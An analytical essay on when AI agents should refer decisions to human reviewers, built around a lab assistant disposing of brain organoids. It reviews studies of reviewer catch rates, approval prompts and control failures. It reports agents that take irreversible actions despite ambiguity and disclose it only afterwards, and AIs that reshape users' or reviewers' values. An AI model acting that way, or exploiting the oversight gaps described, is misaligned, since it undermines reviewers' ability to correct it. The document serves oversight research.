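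Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would be bad too, that person should explain why the present value is the best one nearby, since few values are. Suppose a laboratory holds unwanted dishes for a week before disposal, and a researcher opposes both a longer and a shorter wait. She might say that changing the schedule would cause confusion or be risky. Bostrom and Ord accept that such reasons can be good. If she has none, she may prefer a week only because she is used to it.

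Bostrom and Ord also describe a case meant to show when the burden of changing is only an excuse. A poison in the water slightly dulls everyone's intelligence, and people accept a permanent gene therapy that makes up for it. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to add poison to the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people should also have welcomed the therapy if there had never been any poison.

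RLSP provides one possible answer to the Reversal Test, which is that a parameter's current value may be good because people have been adjusting it. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument that evolution may have tuned human traits, and their replies apply here too. Conditions may have changed since the tuning, and trial and error may never have found the better option. The tuning may also have been for something other than what matters. Farmers adjusted the cages to produce cheap eggs, so their care in doing so is no evidence that the cages are good for hens.

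The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something better could replace it. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's David. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used the rare material to carve an even more beautiful Eve. On Cohen's view, he should have kept David, because people should value a particular thing as well as the amount of beauty in it. A large enough improvement can still justify the loss.

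Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, turns this into a condition. Let x and y be the values of the existing thing and its replacement, and let Δ(x) be the extra weight that the existing thing gets. People should replace it only if

y − x > Δ(x).

If x is worth 10 and Δ(x) is 3, people should keep x rather than accept a replacement worth 12, but they should accept one worth 14. Strangely, as Bader points out, if someone wrongly chooses the replacement worth 12, it gains its own extra weight of 3, and people should then keep it because the one worth 14 is only 2 better. RLSP has a similar weakness, because it cannot distinguish a bad decision that people have lived with from a good one.

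Bader also asks whether we should have an extra bias against bad things that already exist, a question Cohen leaves open. A more immediate problem for an agent that relies on the state of the world is that Cohen wants to conserve what is valuable, but a thing's survival shows at most that somebody wanted it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Reversal Test works for quantities that can go up or down, such as the number of days in a holding period, while Cohen's best examples are individual things, and replacing David with Eve has no obvious opposite. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that favouring the status quo can be rational when there is a deeper reason for it, such as that a valuable thing already exists. He mentions the Coca-Cola Company, which replaced its classic drink in 1985 with one that had done better in blind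 taste tests. Customers objected to losing the old drink, even though they didn't dislike the taste of the new one.

Pugh and colleagues suspect that a thing's history matters more than the fact that it exists. If Michelangelo had just finished Eve and wanted to recarve her into something better, few people would object. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on people's attachment to things in their lives, including things of little value in themselves, because losing them is painful. This version suits an AI agent best because years of care are reasonable evidence that somebody is attached to a thing, even if the agent cannot judge its worth. It gives no reason to keep a vial that nobody remembers, though the vial may still be scientifically valuable.

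### Protecting things without asking

An agent that has inferred what people care about can often avoid the damage without asking, unlike one that only follows a blanket rule. Suppose the assistant needs space and thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody wants an old box of samples. Discarding the box means a loss of 100 if somebody wants it, asking means a loss of 5, and moving it to an empty shelf means a loss of 1. The expected loss from discarding it is 50, so the assistant should move the box without asking. If there is no empty shelf, it should ask.

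A robot can also use evidence from the state of the world to protect things that are too minor for a blanket rule. Jeon and colleagues mention shoes lined up at an entrance. Nobody would want the robot to ask a human about shoes, but it can infer that someone lined them up on purpose and leave them that way.

Sometimes the inferred preference conflicts with an instruction. Shah and colleagues note that this is normal, because people usually give a robot a task when they want something to change. If a researcher asks the assistant to clear a shelf, her request is newer evidence than the dishes still being there, but she may have forgotten about one of them. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell the person about such conflicts and ask what they want. This would be a useful extra trigger for referral, because it would point the reviewer to the dish that someone has been feeding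 every other day instead of to the whole shelf.

The contents of the freezer become weaker evidence of what people want once the assistant starts work. Before then, people decided what stayed. If the assistant keeps a vial this year because it survived last year, the vial's survival next year will partly reflect the assistant's own caution. An assistant that ignored this could become more and more certain that somebody wants to keep worthless vials. It should record what it chose to keep and leave those decisions out of the evidence.

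### When there is no trace to read

Shah and colleagues point out that people need oxygen in the atmosphere, but no human effort put it there. RLSP would therefore infer no preference for it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable AI.

New options cause a similar problem. Suppose the laboratory buys a machine that can run current through a thousand dishes at once. Nobody could do that before, so the shelves would look the same whether people would welcome it or be horrified. In RLSP, the new feature is absent both from every possible past and from everything the algorithm predicts Alice would have done. The difference between the two is therefore zero, and the weight on that feature stays at its prior value.

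This is the same problem as the far-away vase, but here uncertainty about where Alice started doesn't help the robot, because she couldn't have used a machine that didn't exist from any starting point. The more an agent can do that people could not, the more often it will have this problem.

A language model might fill the gap by reasoning from similar cases. It could infer from how people treat laboratory animals that people would want to know before anyone stimulated tissue that might feel pain. But it would first have to recognise the similarity, and a model that classifies the organoids as "cell culture" has no reason to compare them to animals.

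## What the rules fail to refer

A blanket rule does not require the assistant to compare organoids with animals, but whether an action looks irreversible or high-stakes also depends on how the assistant describes the world. Some harms never appear large or permanent in that description, while others build up over many small steps or come from doing nothing.

### Losses the agent cannot describe

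An agent usually estimates stakes by adding up the losses it can foresee. If q_k is how much of the k-th kind of thing an action would destroy, and v_k is the value the agent puts on each unit, its estimate is

L = Σ_k v_k q_k.

Any loss left out of the estimate counts as zero. The laboratory assistant counts nutrient medium, incubator time and staff hours, so it might put the loss from wrongly incinerating a dish of organoids at 40 units. Estimating those items more carefully would still leave out the organoids' possible interests. The high-stakes half of the blanket rule therefore fails in the same way as the novelty trigger, which cannot distinguish two dishes with the same description.

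One missing entry can matter enormously. Williams notes that Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, the slaughter is comparable to killing a million people a year. An agent that orders pork for a canteen and values pigs at their market price would treat the order as a routine purchase.

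The rule works better for irreversible actions, because an agent can test for destruction without moral concepts. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts tool calls into seven classes by simple facts, such as whether a call moves money, commits an outside party, or overwrites data that nobody can recover. The software reads these facts from the tool's specification and ignores the agent's account of what it is doing. Deleting a database table counts as destructive whatever the table contains, and incinerating a dish would too.

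However, Chen's software considers an action's possible losses as well as its class. It puts a figure on what the action could lose, and carries the action out if the figure fits within a reserve. Somebody has to supply the possible losses, and they would be small for destroying a dish of "cell culture". The missing concept then affects the decision by lowering the figure.

The blanket rule should exempt trivial irreversible actions, but deciding what is trivial requires values, so it has this problem too. A laboratory can reduce the problem by exempting things that are easy to replace instead of things that seem unimportant. For example, it could let the assistant destroy something without asking only if a supplier could deliver another within a week. The assistant could then throw away pipette tips freely, but it would have to ask before destroying organoids that took eight months to grow,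 and it would only need to know their age to recognize this. It would also have to ask about skin cells of the same age, so there would be false alarms.

| What the assistant does | What it knows | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Incinerates eight-month-old organoids | No supplier could replace them within a week | Yes |
| Uses the last of a dead patient's tissue | No more exists | Yes |
| Kills a laboratory mouse | A supplier can send another | No |
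| Grows a hundred more organoids | It can discard them later | No |
| Runs current through organoids overnight | The dishes will still be there in the morning | No |

The test catches cases where something particular and slow to replace would be lost. It doesn't help with the mouse, because being able to buy another mouse doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to kill this one.

The planning definition counts growing more organoids as reversible, since discarding the new dishes would restore the old inventory. Chen's scheme also approves purely additive changes in advance, at a price of zero. But if organoids have interests, discarding them, which the definition counts as undoing the action, might be the worst part of the harm.

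### Harms that leave the records unchanged

Overnight stimulation leaves the inventory as it was. If a is the stimulation and m(s) is the part of state s that the assistant records, then

m(a[s]) = m(s),

so the planning definition counts the stimulation as reversible, and relative reachability gives it a penalty of zero. But if the organoids felt pain during the night, nobody can undo that, even though the pain has stopped.

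Deception and breaches of confidence can also leave the laboratory's equipment and samples unchanged. For example, the assistant might tell a donor's sister that the laboratory has destroyed his tissue when it is still in the freezer, or open a researcher's confidential medical note to find out why she is away. Chen's scheme limits how much an agent can read, but gives each act of reading a weight of zero.

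In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harms of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They rated whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which they found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They could mostly measure only the potential for harm, but they found some evidence of actual harm in users who regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A trigger for deleting files or making large payments would not have referred conversations like these to a human.

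One remedy is to record more of what happens. The inventory could include the total hours of current each dish has received. That number can only go up, so a test for irreversible changes can detect each increase. The laboratory could also log who has read each confidential record. Every log entry is permanent, though, so somebody has to choose which ones should trigger a referral.

That choice is fairly easy for lies and broken confidences, because people have long recognised both as wrong. The laboratory can require the assistant to ask before it shares personal information with anyone new, and forbid it to tell donors anything that contradicts its records. These rules will not settle every hard case, but the assistant can follow them without discovering a new moral concept.

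Suffering is much harder to cover when nobody thinks the thing affected can suffer. A log of the electrical stimulation applied to organoids would help even if nobody knew whether they could feel anything, but someone would first have to think the stimulation was worth logging.

### Small steps that add up

The economist Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, considered a similar problem in markets, in which a hundred consumers each choose an option x and together cause a large change X. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he points out that the same people, who each decided only about x, might not have voted for X if anyone had asked them about it directly.

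A threshold on single actions has the same limitation. Suppose the laboratory has 400 vials, together worth 600,000, from a study that has ended. The assistant discards a vial whenever it needs space. The first few hardly matter because the others are similar, but each loss is larger than the one before. Let the total loss after n vials be 600,000 × (n/400)², or 3.75n².

| Vials discarded | Loss from the latest vial | Total loss |
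|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 51 | 379 | 9,754 |
| 200 | 1,496 | 150,000 |
| 400 | 2,996 | 600,000 |

With the earlier threshold of 10,000, the assistant never asks, and the laboratory loses 60 times that amount.

With r = 0.5, p0 = 0.001 and c = 5, asking about even the most valuable vial is worth only about 1.5, so the referral condition isn't met. But if discarding these vials is a mistake, it is probably the same mistake every time, so one answer could cover them all. Asking at the start about the whole practice is worth 0.5 × 0.001 × 600,000 = 300, while c is still about 5. The assistant should therefore refer the practice, but it may never consider the practice if it decides about one vial at a time.

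Small mistakes can be harmless if people correct them quickly enough. In *low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

Christiano wants the AI's total shortfall, compared with an aligned AI, to be at most about ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the delay before training on past decisions can affect new ones, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, this limit is about 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, ignoring constant factors, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is about 10,000, or 0.01 per decision.

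But the average falls only because training corrects the mistakes, so the training signal has to include the loss. If nobody notices the vials disappearing, the assistant keeps making the same mistake, and in this example the total loss grows with the square of the number of vials. Christiano warns that even in a world where every big change happened slowly, the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans do not understand. A later commenter on his post argues that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved, but even if so, those techniques need feedback that includes the loss.

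Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI takes over more of that work, this dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. One company's decision to automate one job may be sensible and easy to reverse, but the loss of human influence from many such decisions might be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if every AI did what it was asked, so a rule applied to one action at a time would refer few of these decisions to humans.

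This forecast is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios and points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted AI progress. The problem with thresholds doesn't depend on that assumption, because the assistant can empty a freezer with current AI.

A cumulative budget works well in the freezer case. Chen's reserve is one example, since it shrinks with each priced action the software allows. If the laboratory allows a total loss of 10,000 from the collection, the assistant has to ask before it discards the 52nd vial, when 349 are still left.

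The budget must cover a long enough period. If it renewed every month and the assistant discarded ten vials a month, the assistant would first ask before the 140th vial, after losses of more than 72,000. It is also hard to know how large the budget should be. In Chen's comparison of four settings, including database work and airline bookings, the reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority to act ranged from 289 to 6,457.

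A budget also fails if the agent values each loss at zero, because the total is then zero too. Under Chen's scheme, such an assistant could grow another dish of organoids every day without using any of its reserve. The laboratory could avoid this problem by counting instead, and have the assistant ask a human after every 50 disposals from the same collection or every 100 hours of electrical stimulation, without deciding what a disposal or an hour is worth.

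People can also review actions in batches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that humans cannot approve every step of an agent's work. It lists batch review as a form of oversight, alongside approval before particular actions. A monthly list showing that 40 vials have gone from the same study would reveal a pattern that no single request shows.

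Neither a budget nor a batch review in one laboratory can detect drift across thousands of organisations. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence across society, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. This might reveal the drift, but people would still have to agree on what to do about it.

### Harm from doing nothing

Most referral rules evaluate an action that the agent proposes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical one:

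refer if p_success < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B.

Here p_success is the agent's confidence that it will succeed, τ is the lowest acceptable confidence, and B is the amount the agent may spend without asking. If the agent proposes nothing, the rule has nothing to evaluate.

Suppose the laboratory sequences a donor's cells to check their quality, and the results show that he has a treatable heart condition. The assistant files the results as it always does. Filing them is a low-stakes, reversible action, so the assistant doesn't ask anyone, and the donor never finds out. He could die without treatment, but the assistant took no single action that the rule would have referred to a human.

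An established routine can cause the same problem. If a researcher approved nightly stimulation three years ago, the assistant may treat each new night as covered by that approval.

Williams argues that avoiding action is not a safe response to moral uncertainty. He considers a society that tries to affect the world as little as possible, even to the point of letting itself die out. It would be less likely to commit wrongs like murder or slavery. But some possible moral catastrophes are failures to help, such as neglecting the more than a billion people living in desperate poverty or under terrible oppression, and this society would go on failing them. It would also learn nothing, so its children would be as ignorant as their parents.

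On some questions, people can make terrible mistakes in either direction. Williams mentions that a country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or too few to protect people from tyrants. A rule that covers only actions would refer a decision to intervene to humans, but not a decision to stay out.

One of Williams's suggestions for governments also works for an AI agent. He criticises the US constitutional amendment that prohibited alcohol because it bound later politicians who would know more about its effects. He recommends sunset clauses, under which a policy changes automatically unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it.

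The laboratory could give every routine an expiry date and have the assistant refer it to a human on that date. If it had 60 routines and reviewed each one yearly, the assistant would make five referrals a month. While it waits for an answer, the assistant should keep feeding the organoids, but it should probably stop electrical stimulation by default.

An expiry date makes the assistant raise a question even when nothing looks new. But a researcher who saw nothing wrong with stimulation last year will probably approve it again unless she has learned something since. Williams therefore strongly emphasizes scientific and moral progress, and keeping society flexible enough to act on what it learns. The blanket rule helps keep society flexible by giving people a chance to stop irreversible commitments.

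Expiry dates do not help the donor, because nobody has listed "not telling donors about heart conditions" as a routine. To protect him, the laboratory needs a rule based on situations, such as asking a doctor whenever a test result suggests that someone is in danger. Such a rule works for dangers people have already thought of, but an agent cannot refer everything else it is not doing to a human, because the list is endless.

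### Changing the people who will answer

Every referral relies on the reviewer's values, and the agent may have helped to shape them. Suppose the assistant writes the laboratory's weekly reports. It calls the organoids "units" and describes their yield, because the researchers like short reports. After two years, the researchers think of them as units too. When the assistant asks about a disposal, the reviewer reads the request carefully, understands it and approves, because she no longer cares about what would once have worried her. No single report was high-stakes, and nobody intended to change her mind.

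*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem by letting a person's preferences change in response to what an AI does. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first round and gives it a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later round +100. The running total is −100 after one round, 0 after two and 100 after three. An AI that plans at least three rounds ahead and maximises the rewards Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him, and he will be satisfied with the result.

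Using Bob's original preferences avoids this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the AI learns his preferences, it will try to keep him that way, even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either can encourage influence that people would not want or is so cautious that the AI can often do nothing.

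The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob should decide. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. An assistant might change a reviewer's values by dulling her concern or by showing her evidence that the concern was mistaken.

A blanket rule doesn't itself give the assistant a reason to change the reviewer's values, but training an agent on people's approval might. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This doesn't prove those conversations harmed the users, but it means a reviewer's satisfaction is weak evidence that the assistant has left her judgement intact.

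One cautious solution is to allow only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues propose an objective based on this idea, but in Bob's case the only policy it allows is doing nothing. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the same would probably happen in many real situations. They prefer to allow some influence and limit it with a budget.

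Let Δ(t) be the distance between a person's expected preferences at time t with the AI and under some baseline. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an educational AI, what a human tutor would do. Kanwal and Tran require

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B.

δ_max is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far they can move from the baseline. If δ_max is 0.1, the AI could move someone by 0.1 in a single step. The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step, so a shift of 0.1 that persists for 50 steps uses 5 units of B. A limit on how much Δ can grow from one step to the next would be closer to the intended limit on speed.

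A corrected formula would still need a way to measure people's values and a suitable baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing the AI with no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences involve harm, such as discrimination or addiction. An assistant that keeps people's values fixed also influences them, for example if researchers would otherwise have become more concerned about organoids. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widely used assistants could slow moral change by anchoring users to values that are becoming obsolete.

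A laboratory can at least check whether its reviewers' values are changing. Before it starts using the assistant, it could ask the researchers to judge 20 test cases, including disposing of organoids and stimulating them. It could repeat this every year and give the same cases to people who don't use the assistant. If only the researchers' answers changed, the assistant might be part of the reason. The comparison wouldn't show whose answers were better, since people who work with organoids every day may have learned something the others haven't.

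## What the reviewer can catch

Suppose the laboratory assistant asks before it incinerates the organoids, and the reviewer cares about such things as much as she ever did. She may still approve the disposal. A referral helps only if she notices something the assistant missed. To notice it, she needs a message that includes the relevant fact, and she must read it carefully enough to see why that fact matters.

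In the referral condition, r is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action. Let m be the chance that the relevant fact reaches her, and a the chance that she acts on it if it does. Then

r = m × a.

### What the message contains

The assistant might ask, "Dispose of 40 expired cell cultures?" This is accurate by the inventory's standards, but it gives the reviewer no reason to think of brains. "Expired" also sounds like a reason to throw the dishes away, though it means only that they have passed a storage limit somebody set for cell cultures.

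A better message would be: "Incinerate 40 dishes? Of these, 37 hold skin cells that a supplier could replace within a week, and 3 hold human brain organoids that were started eight months ago and fed yesterday."

An assistant that works only from the label "cell culture" cannot write the second message, so the reviewer would have to go and look. But the laboratory's records may also include the protocol's title, the start date and the name of the person who feeds the cultures. The assistant can copy these details into the message without knowing why they matter, and a reviewer who has the concepts the assistant lacks can then recognize their significance.

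In 31 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the software agent's approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the message matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

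| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display included a sentence stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, without labeling this a violation. A laboratory could do the same for organoids, because staff can describe what is in the dish without first settling the moral question.

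Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step only rearranged them, and its benefit is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. In all but the first two displays, the volunteers also knew what the user had forbidden, whereas the laboratory's reviewer has no rule about organoids.

Fuller messages take longer to read. Suppose the cost of asking, c, doubles from 5 to 10 along with the reading time, and p0, the assumed chance of an unrecognised wrong, is 0.001. Reviewers catch about 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests with the consequence display than with the short description, so the extra reading is worth it when more than about 16,000 is at stake.

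Listing the agent's assumptions is less promising. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Such a list also would not help with the organoids unless something identified "cell culture" as an assumption.

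### Whether agents mention what they find

An agent can also find a relevant fact and not report it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations match that name. By the paper's standard, an agent may act on an assumption only if its searches confirm the assumption, the user has settled the matter, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while someone can still undo the action.

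The study varied what the search returned and counted how often agents went ahead with a permanent action. It tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents went ahead | Newest models went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
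| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models did well when they had a sign that there was a second reservation. Claude Opus 5.5 opened both reservations and listed the route, date and fare of each. It said it had not cancelled anything and asked which one to cancel, so the user could answer from the message alone.

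Without a sign, the same models went ahead almost every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent is equally likely to act before asking in two situations if everything it may look up is the same in both, just as the assistant is when two dishes have the same description. They conclude that part of the remedy is for tools to indicate when they have left something out. A laboratory's inventory, for example, could return "tissue type not recorded" instead of omitting the field.

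Some agents mentioned the doubt only after the user could no longer act on it. One earlier model, Qwen3.5-27B, often cancelled a reservation permanently after seeing a count of two matching reservations, and in 63% of those runs its final message mentioned the other one. Being able to undo the action didn't make agents more open. When 13 earlier agents had a restore tool, 12 of them sometimes acted despite the count, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the second match in at most half of the runs where they acted. If the assistant moves dishes to a holding shelf for a week, it should therefore have to report what it moved on the same day.

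Asking is also useless if the model can't use the answer to tell the cases apart. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, two of the newest models made 14 changes to an account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes followed an answer that could not have identified the account, and none followed an answer that did. Similarly, a reviewer who is thinking of skin cells will say yes to "Shall I go ahead with the disposal?" A better question is "Does anyone still need the three dishes started eight months ago?", because she has to find out what the dishes are to answer it.

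These tests concern mistaken identity, which a model can recognise as a problem once it sees two records. But an assistant could read "brain organoid" in a protocol title and see nothing to mention. It should therefore include such details even when it has no doubts.

### Whether the reviewer notices

A reviewer may miss a problem even when the message plainly shows the relevant fact. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

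The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model checks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only 6 that a tester stopped.

Based on these counts, the testers would have added little to the automated check. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped about 5% of those. Using both checks on every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The 5% is a rough estimate because the testers stopped only six of these commands, but it is closer to the rate that matters for referral, since the reviewer is there to catch what the automated check missed.

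Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, though people who click through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a researcher whose samples are at risk. The 89% figure doesn't count false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. As the software developer Simon Willison points out, auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

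Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

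In the experiment, the danger was technical and visible in the prompt, so m was close to 1 and the 13.6% is mainly an estimate of a. A moral question that nobody has raised might be harder to notice than a destructive command. But a biologist might notice the words "human brain organoids" more readily than a programmer notices one more command. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

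People who do check may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the supplied tests. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these faults. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases participants went beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. One program left refunds out when it added up a bill, and testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the fault. In five cases participants produced evidence of a fault but didn't recognise what it meant. A reviewer could similarly open the record for each dish, confirm that the dates and numbers match, and approve.

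### What a low catch rate does to the threshold

With c = 5 and p0 = 0.001 as before, Anthropic's figures give much higher thresholds than the earlier 10,000.

| Catch rate r | Basis | Refer when L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Earlier assumption | 10,000 |
| 0.17 | Testers early in a session | 29,400 |
| 0.136 | All testers | 36,800 |
| 0.05 | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 100,000 |

If the right message reached the reviewer only one time in four, an r of 0.136 would fall to 0.034 and the threshold would rise to about 147,000.

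With r = 0.136, the laboratory loses about 2,280 by referring all 1,000 of the earlier disposals, each with 20,000 at stake, instead of gaining 4,990. It loses money because the reviewer's time costs more than the few mistakes she catches would have.

Raising the threshold does not make the disposals below it any safer. A routine approval prompt protects them poorly, so the laboratory needs either a better kind of review or a protection that doesn't depend on review, such as the holding shelf.

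### Asking less often

If reviewers catch less with every prompt, an agent can sometimes protect people better by asking them less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding actions and a reviewer who catches everything at first and gets steadily worse after a set number of reviews. When that number was 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the agent referred everything, compared with 42% if it referred 64% of its actions, the best setting. Across three versions of the reviewer, the best share to refer was between 64% and 72%.

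The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it cannot show that they do. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches far more than is realistic. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing them fewer prompts would not have been enough on its own. Someone who receives two referrals a week might read them quite differently from someone who has just approved a dozen harmless commands, but the experiment didn't include anyone who received so few.

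Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people.

An automated check could handle the familiar dangers and leave the reviewer with fewer, more useful questions. It would still have to refer the disposal of irreplaceable dishes to her even when it flagged no problem, because it may lack the same concepts that the assistant lacks.

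### Reviewing a whole plan

Users of Claude Code reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people engage more with a plan, where they can see what the steps are for. But most individual prompts are for harmless commands, while a plan contains many more things to disagree with, including matters of taste. The difference therefore doesn't show that people are 13 times better at catching dangerous plans.

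Other evidence is less encouraging. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites another coding system whose users approved 82% of plans. Of the ten software practitioners interviewed for the paper, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans without scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Some did so because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. That is reasonable for code but not for an incinerator. Felder and colleagues built a tool that displays a plan's assumptions and lets users edit each part. In a test with 16 developers, users felt more in control but took longer to review.

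*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an older model's plans with 248 people, on everyday tasks such as booking flights. Involving people helped repair imperfect plans, but plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse.

A reviewer can miss the organoids in a plan as easily as in a single prompt. "Clear incubator 3 by Friday, discarding expired cultures" has a purpose and a deadline, and both make it easier to approve. A plan for the laboratory should list anything irreplaceable separately, with the plain facts about it.

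The reviewer's options matter too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends making it clearer whether an action can be undone and distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. If the reviewer refuses to let the assistant incinerate dish 14, she may want it to stop clearing the incubator rather than move on to dish 15.

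Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. Rules they wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than asking them to approve each action or letting a model decide.

A laboratory can measure its own catch rate using Anthropic's method. It could occasionally send the reviewer a made-up referral that includes a fact she ought to question, and her approval would have no effect. If she stopped 20 out of 50, r would be about 0.4 and the threshold 12,500. The tests might also keep her alert, since she would know that some requests are wrong. But somebody has to think of the facts to plant, so the tests would only measure how well she catches moral questions that a colleague has already noticed.

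## What the rules cost in usefulness

A blanket rule causes more delay and takes more of reviewers' time when agents often do something irreversible or refer many harmless actions.

### How many actions a blanket rule would refer

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common irreversible actions are in real use. Anthropic had Claude classify each of 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls that customers' agents had made using Claude through the public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

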